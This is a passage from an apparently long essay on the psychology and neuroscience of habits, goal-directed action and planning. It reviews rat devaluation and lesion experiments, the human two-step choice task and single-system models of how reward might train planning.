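Among vertebrates, the evidence fits the order the tower predicts. Mugan and MacIver point out that the basal ganglia, which support habits, have a similar organisation in mammals and in lampreys, jawless fish from a very old lineage. The best candidates for planning are mammals and birds, which appeared much later. Cases like *Portia* make the order less certain outside the vertebrates.

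Even if every animal that plans turned out to learn from reward, that would not show that reward trained its planning. Every animal with fur has a backbone, and backbones evolved first, but they did not produce fur. Natural selection could have added planning after reinforcement learning, as Yudkowsky supposes. Or reinforcement learning may be so much easier to evolve than planning that any animal with a brain complex enough to plan already has it.

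Comparing species can more easily count against the nested view than support it. An animal that could plan but could not learn from reward at any stage of its life would show that planning doesn't always need reinforcement to train it. Finding both abilities in many species would leave the question open, because training happens within an individual animal's lifetime, which a comparison of species doesn't show.

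## Rats and the devalued food reward

Whether reward trains planning depends on what happens within one animal's life, and psychologists have studied this most closely in rats. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. Some rats found food every time and others never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day onwards. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day.

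A single meal could not have taught the rats the route if they had been using the simple model-free rule. That rule updates the value of each turn using the stored value of the next junction. On day 11 those values were all zero, so the food would have raised only the value of the last turn. The value of the first junction would have stayed at zero until the 14th rewarded run. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded runs and used it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

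The latent learning experiment did not prove unequivocally that animals can learn without reinforcement. Something other than food could have rewarded the unfed rats, such as getting out of the maze at the end of a run. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often described the experiment incorrectly. One error was to treat it as unequivocal proof.

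Another of Tolman's maze results has been harder to repeat. In the sunburst maze, rats seemed to find a shortcut to food after learning a different route. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers 46 attempts to repeat this across 12 studies, and only a few succeeded. The rats mostly showed no preference, or chose the outermost paths or those next to the route they knew. The wider case for maps in the brain rests on other evidence, according to the meta-analysis.

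Mazes also make it hard to tell what an animal has learned. Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that rats may have special mechanisms for dealing with space, or may simply approach things they associate with food, as in classical conditioning. Later researchers therefore went back to experiments in which rats press a lever.

### Training, illness and a test without food

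Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then, without letting the rats press the lever, they gave half of them an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with illness from lithium chloride injections. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

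The second food made the comparison fair because both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite or a fear of the box would have affected them equally. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The last stage had to take place without food because food would have let the rats learn by reinforcement. A rat that pressed and got a pellet it now disliked would have had a negative prediction error, and after a few more pellets it would have pressed less without forecasting anything. *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study, found that rats with an aversion to their food pellets pressed as much as other rats when no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned.

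Rats still learn during a test without food. Each press fails to produce the expected pellet, so pressing gradually declines. But this happens in both groups, and neither learns anything about how the pellets now taste. The difference between the groups must come from the rats' existing knowledge that pressing produces this food and that the food is now unpleasant. In the planner's equation, the illness lowers R(s′), the worth of the pellet, and the value of pressing falls with it. The illness does not change the model-free value of pressing, because no press has produced a pellet since the pellets became unpleasant.

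Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes as soon as the value of its outcome or its link to that outcome changes. Experimenters can break that link by delivering the food just as often whether or not the rat presses the lever. A goal-directed rat then presses less, because pressing no longer gains it anything. A habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

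Adams and Dickinson's result also applies to the most familiar example of reinforcement, a rat that presses a lever more and more often as it earns food. After moderate training, its pressing depends at least partly on a forecast of the food, even though the rat seems to be just repeating what was rewarded.

### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams found that longer training removed this sensitivity. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rats with more training kept pressing the lever even after the experimenters had devalued the food. The same lever press now depended on the situation instead of the forecast.

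The reward schedule, as well as the amount of training, affects whether a habit forms. Dolan and Dayan note that habits form most readily on interval schedules, in which a press earns food only after some time has passed since the last reward. Pressing faster earns little extra food on an interval schedule, but it earns more on a ratio schedule, where food depends on the number of presses. *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* reports on mice trained on both kinds of schedule in different contexts. After devaluation, the mice pressed less in the ratio context but not in the interval context, so a single animal can have a habit in one context and act with a goal in another. Damage to the premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements, left the mice with habits in both contexts.

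Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, reproduced the effect of training in 27 mice whose heads were held still, which lets a microscope follow the same neurons for weeks. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group had two days of training on the final interval schedule and the other had seven. Before each test, the mice could drink as much as they liked of one flavour for 45 minutes, either the one they had worked for or the other. Mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other, while those with seven days pressed about as much after either.

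In a further test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds by itself, but each press restarted the wait. The best strategy was not to press the lever. The mice with more training pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

### Lesions that separate the two forms of control

Researchers have damaged parts of the rat brain to find out whether goal-directed action and habit depend on the same tissue. In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported on two neighbouring areas of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to Dolan and Dayan's summary, rats with damage to the prelimbic area ignored the food's value even after short training, when an intact rat would have taken it into account. Rats with damage to the infralimbic area still took the value into account after long training, when an intact rat would have acted out of habit.

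In 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin and his colleagues found a similar division in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of the input from the cortex. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle of the brain, formed habits early, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, nearer the side, remained goal-directed even after long training.

Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Each form of control can fail while the other continues, so neither is just a weaker version of the other. If damage had impaired only one form, that form might simply have been more fragile.

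Manusky and colleagues obtained a similar result without destroying any tissue. They used a virus to give neurons in the dorsolateral striatum a receptor that lets a drug inhibit them. Inhibiting these neurons in mice with long training restored their sensitivity to both the value of the drink and the rule that pressing delayed it. This suggests that the mice had kept the knowledge needed for goal-directed action while they were pressing the lever out of habit.

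The division between brain areas is less clear than the main results suggest. The prelimbic area connects to the dorsomedial striatum, as expected if they form one circuit, but Dolan and Dayan found no known direct connection from the infralimbic area to the dorsolateral striatum. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that neither prelimbic nor infralimbic damage affected how rats learned a sequence of actions.

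Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with damage to the wider region could still learn to hold back when a press prevented food from coming, but failed to press less when the same amount of food came whatever they did. A model-free learner might well show this pattern. When pressing prevents food, presses go unrewarded and their stored value falls. When food comes regardless, it still sometimes arrives just after a press, so the stored value can stay high.

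People with damage to a comparable region have a similar difficulty. Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, discuss a study of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients had more trouble adjusting their behaviour when the goal changed than healthy people or patients with temporal lobe damage did.

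The lesion experiments support the claim that goal-directed action and habit are distinct. They don't show whether one is nested within the other, because the rats were adults that had been learning from rewards all their lives.

The timing of the damage can also change the result. Dolan and Dayan report that prelimbic damage before training prevents rats from acquiring goal-directed action, while the same damage after training leaves it intact. A rat can therefore need the prelimbic area to learn a goal-directed action but not to perform it later. Perhaps reinforcement is likewise needed to acquire planning but not to use it afterwards.

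A newly learned lever press starts as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with practice. If reward first built habits and the habits then gave rise to planning, as in the nested view, we would expect the press to start as a habit. The observed order does not refute the nested view, because the rat may have acquired a general ability to plan before it ever saw a lever. But it does show that a rat can plan to press a lever without first having a habit of pressing it.

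### How a rat learns what a food is worth

A planner must also know what each outcome is worth, and rats seem to learn much of this by eating or drinking it. Balleine and Dickinson discovered this in 1991 when they made thirsty rats ill just once, straight after their only session of pressing a lever for sugar water. In a later test, only rats that had tasted the sugar water again since the illness pressed the lever less.

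Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain this in two steps. The illness creates a hidden association between the sugar water and sickness, which doesn't yet affect pressing. When the rat next drinks the sugar water, the association makes it taste bad, so the rat learns that sugar water is no longer worth working for. They call the second step incentive learning.

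Hunger works in much the same way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for food pellets, then tested them without pellets when they were less hungry. Being less hungry reduced their pressing only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Apparently, a rat that has only eaten pellets when hungry does not know that they are less enjoyable on a full stomach. Long training usually removed this effect, as one would expect of a habit, but the effect returned in a final experiment in which the rats had eaten more of the pellets while less hungry.

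The psychologist Robert Rescorla questioned whether incentive learning is always necessary. He trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water, and then paired one of these outcomes with illness. The rats then performed the action that had earned that outcome less often, although they had not tasted the outcome again since the pairing.

Balleine and colleagues think the results differ because of how close each action was to the food. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Illness reduced panel pushing straight away, but reduced lever pressing only after the rat had tasted the food again. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so pressing or pulling was the last thing they did before eating.

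To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half received the injection immediately afterwards and half six hours later, a delay that made an aversion to the sugar water unlikely. In a test without sugar water, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, all the rats became ill straight after drinking the sugar water. Half then tasted it again, while the rest had plain water. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

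Balleine and colleagues conclude that the last action before the food depends on a Pavlovian process, in which the expected food attracts or repels the animal directly. The earlier action depends on what the animal has learned by tasting the food. If so, a drop in the last action is poor evidence of planning, because the rat may be avoiding a place it associates with food that made it ill.

Incentive learning partly answers Clatterbuck's question to Dennett about what evaluates an animal's forecasts. The animal scores an outcome by how it tasted the last time the animal consumed it in its current state, so experience provides R(s′) in the planner's equation. The rat can use this updated value in any plan that leads to the drink. This falls short of reinforcement training the planner, because the rat does nothing to earn the drink that changes the value, and so no action becomes more or less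 likely as a result of being rewarded.

Some values may not need this kind of experience. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain water or a salt solution when they did not need salt. When they later ran short of salt, the rats that had earned the solution pressed more than the others, even though no liquid came. These rats had noticed the salt but had earned it only when they did not need it, so an inherited appetite for salt probably raised its value when the need arose. In that case, natural selection would have supplied the value the rats used in planning.

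### Looking for habits in people

Human versions of these experiments at first matched the results from rats. Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues gave people either a little or a lot of training in an action that earned food, and then devalued the food. Dolan and Dayan report that people with little training then responded less, while those with a lot of training did not. In the group with more training, activity in part of the putamen, the human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, had increased over the sessions.

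In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. People do have habits outside the laboratory, so the training may have been too short, or the participants may have noticed the change in value and stopped to think.

Eder and colleagues tested whether responses that seem automatic are really unaffected by the value of the reward. In a brain scanner, 41 people playing stockbrokers learned which symbols, standing for companies, went with which made-up currencies. Separately, they learned which buttons earned which currencies. When a symbol then appeared, they more often pressed the button that earned the matching currency, although they had never practised pressing it in response to that symbol. Many researchers attribute such cue-driven responses to a habit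 system.

After the experimenters announced that one currency had become worthless, its symbol no longer increased pressing. Some theories link the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to deciding when control is worth the effort. Eder and colleagues had predicted, in a plan that other scientists reviewed before the data came in, that activity there would rise because people would need to suppress the old response. It fell instead, which suggests that people were using the currency's present value when they saw the symbol, without extra effort to hold back.

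Earlier studies had found that such cues still had an effect after people had eaten their fill of the food. Eder and colleagues suspect that popcorn keeps some of its appeal even after people have eaten a lot of it, whereas a worthless currency has none. In a related experiment, spoiling the taste of lemonade eliminated the effect of its cue when people expected to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but not when they expected to drink it later. People may therefore appear to have a habit when they just don't care enough to change what they are doing.

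These results make it risky to infer a separate habit system just because someone fails to respond to a change in value. They do not overturn the findings in rats, because the participants had not practised one response to one symbol thousands of times.

### Habits without stored values

Most neuroscientists have treated habits as model-free learning and goal-directed action as planning. The match is natural, since a stored value does not change when a rat becomes averse to its food. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that this match is a mistake. On their account, habits come from repetition alone, so an animal tends to repeat what it has usually done in a given situation, whether or not that was rewarded. They assign both model-free learning and planning to the goal-directed system, because both estimate future reward.

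Such a habit could grow by a simple rule. Suppose each action in a situation has a habit strength H between 0 and 1. Each time the animal takes an action, that action's strength rises by α(1 − H), and the strength of every other action falls by α times its current value. This is Cross's rule with the reward replaced by a constant. If the animal chose actions only in proportion to these strengths, the replicator equation would give an average change of zero, because every action in effect brings the same reward. Habits would drift at random, like genes that don't affect survival. Habits of this kind are not selected by their consequences, so something else has to steer them towards useful actions.

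In the model of Miller and colleagues, the value-based system adapts to a change in reward faster than the habit system. They simulated a learner for which action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swapped. The value-based system soon came to prefer B, but the habit system continued to favour A until the learner had chosen B consistently for a long time. The model also reproduces the findings that habits grow with long training and are insensitive to devaluation.

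In this model, goal-directed control therefore trains habits by producing the actions that they copy. Miller and colleagues describe another theory, by Karl Friston and his colleagues, in which goal-directed control also trains habits. A simulated animal in a T-shaped maze first checks a cue that shows where the reward is. After about 20 trials with the reward in the same place, it goes there directly, and it forms a habit by keeping track of its own goal-directed choices. In both theories, the training runs in the opposite direction to the one the tower suggests.

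If Miller and colleagues are right, the lesion experiments separate repetition from value-based choice but do not show whether model-free learning and planning are distinct. In support, Miller and colleagues cite brain scans of people doing choice tasks, in which signals related to the values from model-free learning and from planning appear in largely the same regions. Those regions overlap mainly with the ones that support goal-directed action.

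Miller and colleagues' proposal has a problem because it calls a purely model-free learner goal-directed, even though such a learner fails the devaluation test. They have to define goal-directed control by whether the brain represents value, instead of by how the animal behaves when value changes. The devaluation test alone also can't show whether a habit depends on a stored value or is just a repeated action, since either would keep a rat pressing for food it no longer wants.

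To distinguish model-free learning from habits formed by repetition, an experimenter could train a rat on two levers that give the same reward per press, but make one available far more often. After long training, a model-free learner would store about the same value for both levers. A learner that forms habits by repetition would favour the lever it had pressed more, if it had practised both in the same situation.

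## The two-step choice task

A devaluation test gives only a few minutes of useful data per rat, because the rat soon learns that pressing no longer brings food. The test also shows which kind of control guides the rat's behaviour, but not why. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed an explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. A choice task published in 2011 then let researchers look for both kinds of control on every trial.

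### Two controllers and a rule for choosing between them

In this proposal, the brain has two controllers, a planner and a model-free learner. Each controller estimates how inaccurate its values are likely to be, and the animal takes the value of each action from whichever controller is less uncertain, even if the other value is higher. If the model-free learner's value for pressing a lever were 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.03, and the planner's were 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.01, the animal would use 0.6.

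The two controllers make errors for different reasons. The planner makes better use of experience, because anything it learns about one state immediately affects its forecasts for every action that could lead there. Stored values improve more slowly, because the effect of a reward may spread back only one step at a time, as it would have in Tolman's maze with 14 junctions. But the planner has to approximate, so each extra step of its search adds some error, whereas looking up a stored value adds none. Neither controller's estimates ever become completely certain, because the task might change and make old experience irrelevant.

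Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food tray. Early in training, the planner's estimates were more certain than the stored values for both actions. After long training, the stored value became more certain for the lever press, which is further from the food, so pressing became a habit. The planner kept control of entering the tray, which takes one step less to evaluate. In real rats, actions also stay sensitive to devaluation after long training if the rat can perform two actions for two different foods. The model explains this too, because a rat with more to learn has less experience of each action, which reduces the certainty of the stored values more than that of the planner's estimates.

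The researchers built the model to explain findings like these, so the match is a weak test of it. The evidence about the food tray is also weak, because the result in the experiment they cite was statistically significant only when intact rats were analysed together with two brain-damaged groups. Balleine and colleagues' work suggests another explanation, that a Pavlovian attraction to the expected food governs the last action before eating, however certain the planner's estimates are.

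The proposal is close to the co-equal view, except that it doesn't cover evolution. Both controllers learn from the same experience, a separate rule chooses between them, and neither trains the other. However, Daw, Niv and Dayan assumed this separation to isolate their idea about uncertainty. They added that other links between the systems, particularly through learning, were "certainly also important".

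### One trial, worked through

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the two methods often lead to different choices. On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a red screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the person picks one, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so people have to keep learning, but the 70/30 split never changes.

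Suppose someone chooses A and, unusually, gets the blue screen, where the symbol they pick pays 1. For simplicity, assume that each screen has a single value, all values start at 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.5. A model-free learner credits the payment to choosing A. The prediction error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the value of A rises by half of that, to 0.7. B stays at 0.4, so the learner chooses A again.

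A planner raises the value of the blue screen from 0.4 to 0.7 instead, then works out where each choice is likely to lead:

A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

B = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

The planner switches to B, because B is the usual way to reach blue. The same sums give the next choice after each of the four things that can follow A:

| Result of choosing A | Model-free values | Model-free choice | Planner's values | Planner's choice |
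|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (common), paid | A 0.70, B 0.40 | A | A 0.61, B 0.49 | A |
| Red (common), unpaid | A 0.20, B 0.40 | B | A 0.26, B 0.34 | B |
| Blue (rare), paid | A 0.70, B 0.40 | A | A 0.49, B 0.61 | B |
| Blue (rare), unpaid | A 0.20, B 0.40 | B | A 0.34, B 0.26 | A |

The two methods disagree only after a rare transition. For the model-free learner, all that matters is whether the last trial paid.

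A model-free learner can also credit A indirectly, using the stored value of the screen that A led to, much as Lind's simulated ravens came to value a token. In the worked trial this would leave A at 0.4, because blue's stored value was only 0.4 when it appeared. The standard model of the task, set out in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, allows for both kinds of credit.

### What people chose and what the scanner showed

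Seventeen adults did 201 trials each in a brain scanner. They had practised beforehand, and they knew that each first choice led mainly to one of the two screens, but not which one. As a group, they tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded, as a model-free learner would. They also took account of whether the transition had been common or rare, as a planner would. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that calculates both sets of values and takes a weighted average. The median weight on planning was 39 per cent, with the rest on model-free learning.

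With those weights, A has a value of 0.62 and B has a value of 0.48 in the worked trial, so the person would probably repeat A. B would have the higher value only if planning had a weight of more than about 71 per cent.

Participants differed widely. Of the 17, 14 showed a clear effect of reward and 10 showed the planner's pattern, but only 7 showed both. Part of the mixture in the group result may therefore come from averaging people who mostly planned with people who mostly didn't.

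Earlier studies had linked activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to model-free prediction errors, so Daw and colleagues expected their brain scans to show only those errors there. The signal they found also reflected predictions from planning, and did so more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues later scanned 86 people doing a variant of the task and also found signals related to planning in the ventral striatum, as well as in the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, 2025).

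A planner has no use for a prediction error of this kind, so it is odd to find one calculated from a planner's forecasts. To improve its model, a planner needs a record of which state followed which action and what reward was there. It doesn't need to correct a stored total of future reward. Daw and colleagues therefore suggest that the planner may help to train the model-free learner. Errors in the planner's predictions would strengthen or weaken stored tendencies to act, until the model-free learner had stored the planner's choices and could make them without planning.

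That would be nesting, but with planning as the trainer, as in Miller and colleagues' account of habits. The scans are only weak evidence for it. They show that the signal varied with the planner's predictions, but not that it changed any stored value. Activity measured in the striatum also includes input from the cortex, which may be the source of the part related to planning.

### The cost of planning

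In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman review experiments that change how much people rely on each method. When people had to hold two numbers in mind during a trial, they showed almost no sign of planning. Magnetic stimulation that disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for deliberate control, made people rely more on model-free learning. These results suggest that planning draws on limited mental resources.

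The evidence from differences between people is less consistent. Kool and colleagues cite studies in which people who planned more also did better on tests of mental control and general intelligence. But among the 67 people with alcohol use disorder in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study, planning in the task was not significantly associated with performance on tests of working memory, reasoning or mental speed. Over the following year, though, those who had planned more in the task were better at drinking less when they intended to.

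If planning takes effort, the brain should plan only when the benefit justifies it. Kool and colleagues propose that the brain tracks the average reward each method has earned in a given task, subtracts a penalty for effort from the planner's average, and then compares the results to choose a method. On this account, reinforcement adjusts when the brain plans, based on the reward planning has earned. This is a limited form of nesting, since reward would not change how the planner makes its forecasts, but it resembles Alexander's speculation that a system learns when to let its planning module decide. Under the uncertainty rule of 2005, past reward has no such role, because the more certain controller is chosen regardless of how much reward it has earned.

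Kool and colleagues also give an example of reinforcement helping someone plan. A person may learn a habit of checking the traffic report before leaving work, because it helps them plan the best route home. The habit gives them more information to plan with, but doesn't change their method of planning.

The cost account predicts that people will plan more when more money is at stake. The original task cannot test this properly because planning barely increases earnings in it. Kool and colleagues describe simulations of learners that ranged from purely model-free to purely planning. How much a learner planned was not systematically related to how much money it earned. They credit Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan with a similar finding in 2015.

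For example, suppose the best symbol on the red screen pays 60 per cent of the time and the best on the blue screen pays 50 per cent. Choosing A then earns an average of 0.57 payments per trial, and choosing B earns 0.53. Always choosing A instead of B would bring one extra payment in 25 trials.

Planning earns more reward in later versions of the task, including one used in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' variant, where the symbols were worth between −5 and 5 points, the average weight on planning was 63 per cent. This is higher than in the original study, as we would expect if people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. But the studies also had different participants, and the variant used a story about spaceships and aliens, which may have made the rules easier to follow.

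Age makes a clearer difference. Kool and colleagues report that children show almost no planning in the task, and that planning develops through adolescence into adulthood. We would expect this pattern if reward trained the planner, but also if planning depended on parts of the brain that mature late, or if young children found the rules hard to understand.

### When one method looks like the other

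Akam, Costa and Dayan also showed that a learner that makes no forecasts can produce the planner's pattern of choices. If a rat does thousands of trials and only a few arrangements of rewards ever occur, it may learn to recognise these arrangements, such as "blue is currently rewarded", and store a separate value for A and B in each. After a reward on blue, it recognises the arrangement and chooses B, because B has led to reward in that arrangement before. A planner would make the same choice in the worked trial, but the rat makes it without forecasting where B leads.

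In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious problem for animal versions of the task, which usually require a lot of training. They say some of them have found direct evidence of such a strategy in mice. An experimenter could test for it by swapping the destinations of A and B. A planner would change its first choice as soon as it learned where each symbol now led, while an animal using the strategy would have to relearn its values for each arrangement, unless it had met such swaps before.

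This objection applies less to the human task. The payment probabilities of the four second-stage symbols drift independently, so there is no small set of arrangements for people to recognise, and they have little time in 201 trials to form a habit for each arrangement.

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, point out that a planner can also look model-free if it has the wrong model, forgets to update its goal or makes a mistake in its search. For example, a person may wrongly think that the destinations change over time. After A leads to blue, this person may decide that A now goes to blue 60 per cent of the time and B only 40 per cent. With blue worth 0.7 and red 0.4, A scores 0.58 and B 0.52, so the person chooses A again. This choice looks like model-free learning in the table, even though the person planned it.

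In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little sign of simple model-free learning. Some of the 61 per cent that Daw and colleagues attributed to model-free learning may reflect confusion about the rules. If so, the task gives less support to the idea that two controllers compete in every choice, but this doesn't weaken the evidence from lesion experiments on rats.

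Other behaviour may fit neither category. Someone who repeats a choice if it was just rewarded and switches if it wasn't needs to remember only the last trial, but would also look model-free. Collins and Cockburn suspect that much of the fast learning in human experiments comes from memory of recent events, and that the brain's own model-free learning is fairly slow. In the original study, the median learning rates for the two stages were 0.54 and 0.42, so people closed about half the gap between expectation and result on each trial.

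Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used a language model to write and revise candidate models of the choices 548 people made in the task. They scored the models on predictive accuracy with a penalty for complexity, where lower scores are better. A simplified model-free learner scored 258, and a simplified mixture of model-free learning and planning scored 255. Searches that started from either of these produced models that averaged about 221, so adding planning to model-free learning helped far less than the changes the search found. A model that predicts choices well need not describe how the brain makes them, but people's choices clearly contain regularities that the simple mixture misses.

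### Rats with a silenced hippocampus and mice in changing mazes

In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody trained rats on a version of the two-step task and found that the rats' choices mostly followed the planner's pattern. When the researchers temporarily silenced the dorsal hippocampus, part of a region important for memory and navigation, the choices showed less of this pattern. This suggests that the hippocampus helps rats to plan even outside mazes. But if well-trained rats can produce the pattern by recognising which arrangement they are in, the hippocampus might instead support that recognition.

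Pereira and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by changing the problem on every trial. Their maze has 36 towers in a square grid, joined by removable walkways. A light comes on at a randomly chosen tower, and the mouse gets water if it goes there and pokes its nose into a port. Another tower then lights up, so both the start and the goal keep changing. A mouse could still do fairly well by always heading towards the light. The researchers therefore generated about 170,000 layouts and picked two in which the shortest route often leads away from the goal at first.

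Eight mice worked through four layouts in turn, beginning with one in which every neighbouring pair of towers was connected. The experiment measured how often they chose the shortest route at junctions where it did not start in the direction of the goal. The second layout was the first to require detours. On their first day in it, the mice chose the shortest route only slightly more often than chance, but they improved sharply the next day. In each of the last two layouts, they were well above chance from the first day.

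Neither a habit of running one particular route nor ordinary model-free learning can explain this. A model-free learner would need separate values for each goal, and a mouse that completed 100 trials in a session would visit each of the 36 goals only about three times. The mice must have learned how the towers were connected, but they may not have forecast each route step by step. A mouse that had stored how far apart the towers were could move to whichever neighbouring tower was nearest the goal. Pereira and colleagues' model of the mice's choices scores each move by how much it shortens the remaining route, so it fits both possibilities.

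The mice also seem to have become better at handling new mazes, which bears on the training test. Reward might have trained them to learn layouts faster or search them more effectively, as in Dennett's account of animals that learn how to learn. But the layouts differed in difficulty, and the mice may just have learned that the walkways could change. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could let one group explore a series of layouts without reward, reward another group for reaching goals in them, and compare how quickly each group masters a new one.

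### Planning a few steps and then using stored values

The planner in the worked trial is less separate from reinforcement than it looks. It raised blue from 0.4 to 0.7 by a prediction error, just as the model-free learner raised A, and then looked one step ahead to see which choice would lead there. Mehdi Keramati and his colleagues proposed in 2016 that people generally choose in this way, with a single system that plans a few steps and then relies on stored values. Researchers call the idea "plan-until-habit". If the search covers n actions, the value of the first one is

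Q(s, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards that the world model predicts, and V(sₙ) is the stored value of the state at the end of the search. The animal depends heavily on stored values when the search is short, but is almost a pure planner when the search is long enough.

*A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (Okitsu and Sakai, 2026) extended the idea and used it to simulate conditioning experiments. The simulated animal could move to a lever, move to the food tray and eat. It looked three actions ahead, just far enough to reach the food. It learned its world model and its stored values by correcting prediction errors.

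The first result it reproduced was the growth of habits. The simulated animal worked for food for between one and 40 sessions before the researchers changed the value of the food from 1 to −1. The longer the training, the less this change reduced lever pressing. The animal soon learned what followed each action, but its stored values built up slowly and so contributed more and more to the total, without one controller taking over from another. In a simplified case, the forecast of food might add 1 to the value of pressing, and the stored value might add nothing early in training and 4 later. Devaluing the food would then lower the total from 1 to −1 early on, but only from 5 to 3 after long training, so the animal would keep pressing.

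The model also reproduced Pavlovian conditioning, with the simulated animal going to the tray more during a signal that predicted food. It reproduced a third effect, in which a signal for one food makes an animal work harder at an action that earns the same food. In the model, this effect depends on forecasting which food is coming, and it disappeared when the search was too short to reach the food. This fits Eder and colleagues' stockbroker game, in which a symbol lost its influence once the currency it predicted became worthless.

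A single system could in principle explain the lesion experiments too. Damage that shortened the search would make a rat rely more on stored values, and damage to the stored values would make a well-trained rat sensitive to the food's value again. Double dissociations would then show that the two parts of the calculation can fail separately, but not that each can choose actions by itself. Okitsu and Sakai did not simulate brain damage or the two-step task, so they have not tested this.

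Okitsu and Sakai acknowledge that search depth still affects the balance between planning and stored values. They fixed the depth themselves, but an animal with a single system would need some way to set it, which is a problem like choosing between two controllers. The time available may partly determine the depth, since Keramati and his colleagues found that people planned fewer steps ahead under more time pressure. Reward could also adjust the depth, so that an animal searched further in situations where this had led to more reward before. That would be a form of nesting inside one system, but neither study shows that it happens.

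### The case against two categories

Collins and Cockburn accept that the distinction between model-free learning and planning has been useful, but they object to treating the two as basic units of the brain, since each combines several processes. Planning requires knowing which states follow which actions and what the outcomes are worth, then searching and choosing. Some of these processes may also serve model-free learning. Both methods need to turn a sensation, such as the taste of an apple, into a value, and both need a rule for when to take the best option found so far and when to explore. The brain also has to work out what counts as a state, which the researcher normally defines in advance for a simulated learner.

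An experiment that reduces planning is therefore hard to interpret. People who hold numbers in mind while doing the two-step task may forget which transition has just occurred, lose track of where A and B usually lead, or skip the calculation. Any of these would lower the fitted weight on planning. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex raises the same problem.

Collins and Cockburn also doubt that model-free learning and habit are the same thing. People who are more goal-directed in devaluation tests show more planning in choice tasks, but researchers have struggled to find a similar link between habits and model-free learning. Habits are also hard to produce in human experiments, even though choices that look model-free are common. Miller and colleagues' theory that habits come from repetition alone would explain this mismatch.

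If this criticism is right, "reinforcement" and "planning" each refer to several processes, and neither could train or be trained as a whole. An animal might use reward to learn which features of a situation to treat as a state, or when a longer search is worthwhile, but not to learn which state follows which. The removal test would also be harder to interpret, because damage to a process that both methods use, such as valuing outcomes, would impair both even if neither had trained the other.

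## Dopamine as a teaching signal for values and for world models

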